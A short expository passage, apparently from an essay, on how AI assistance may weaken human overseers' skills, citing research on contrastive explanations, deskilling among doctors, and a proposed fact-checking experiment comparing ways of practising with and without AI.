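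Hints are harder to give in oversight than in tutoring. A maths tutor can hint at an answer because a teacher has supplied it, but an assistant checking a stronger model's work may not know where the error is. It could still point the overseer to a relevant passage, or ask what they expect to find before showing its own view.

The way an AI explains its choice may also affect the overseer's skill. Trattner cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues (2025) on recommending exercises. People made better decisions on their own after seeing contrastive explanations, which compare the AI's choice with an alternative, than after seeing explanations of the AI's choice alone.

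Regular work without AI is the obvious remedy for experts. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, argues that lost skill is in principle the simplest kind of harm to reverse, since people can resume the practice they gave up. But nobody has established how much practice is enough. The Polish doctors did nearly half their later examinations without AI, so if they lost skill, that much unaided work did not prevent it.

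Trattner proposes an experiment that would test these remedies on fact-checking. One group would practise with an AI that gives its verdict first, a second with an AI that shows evidence and asks for their judgement before giving a verdict, and a third without AI. A fourth group would do something unrelated. After a delay, everyone would judge new claims without AI. The comparison with the third group matters most for oversight, because people could learn more with an assistant than with no practice and still be worse at checking than if they had done the work themselves.
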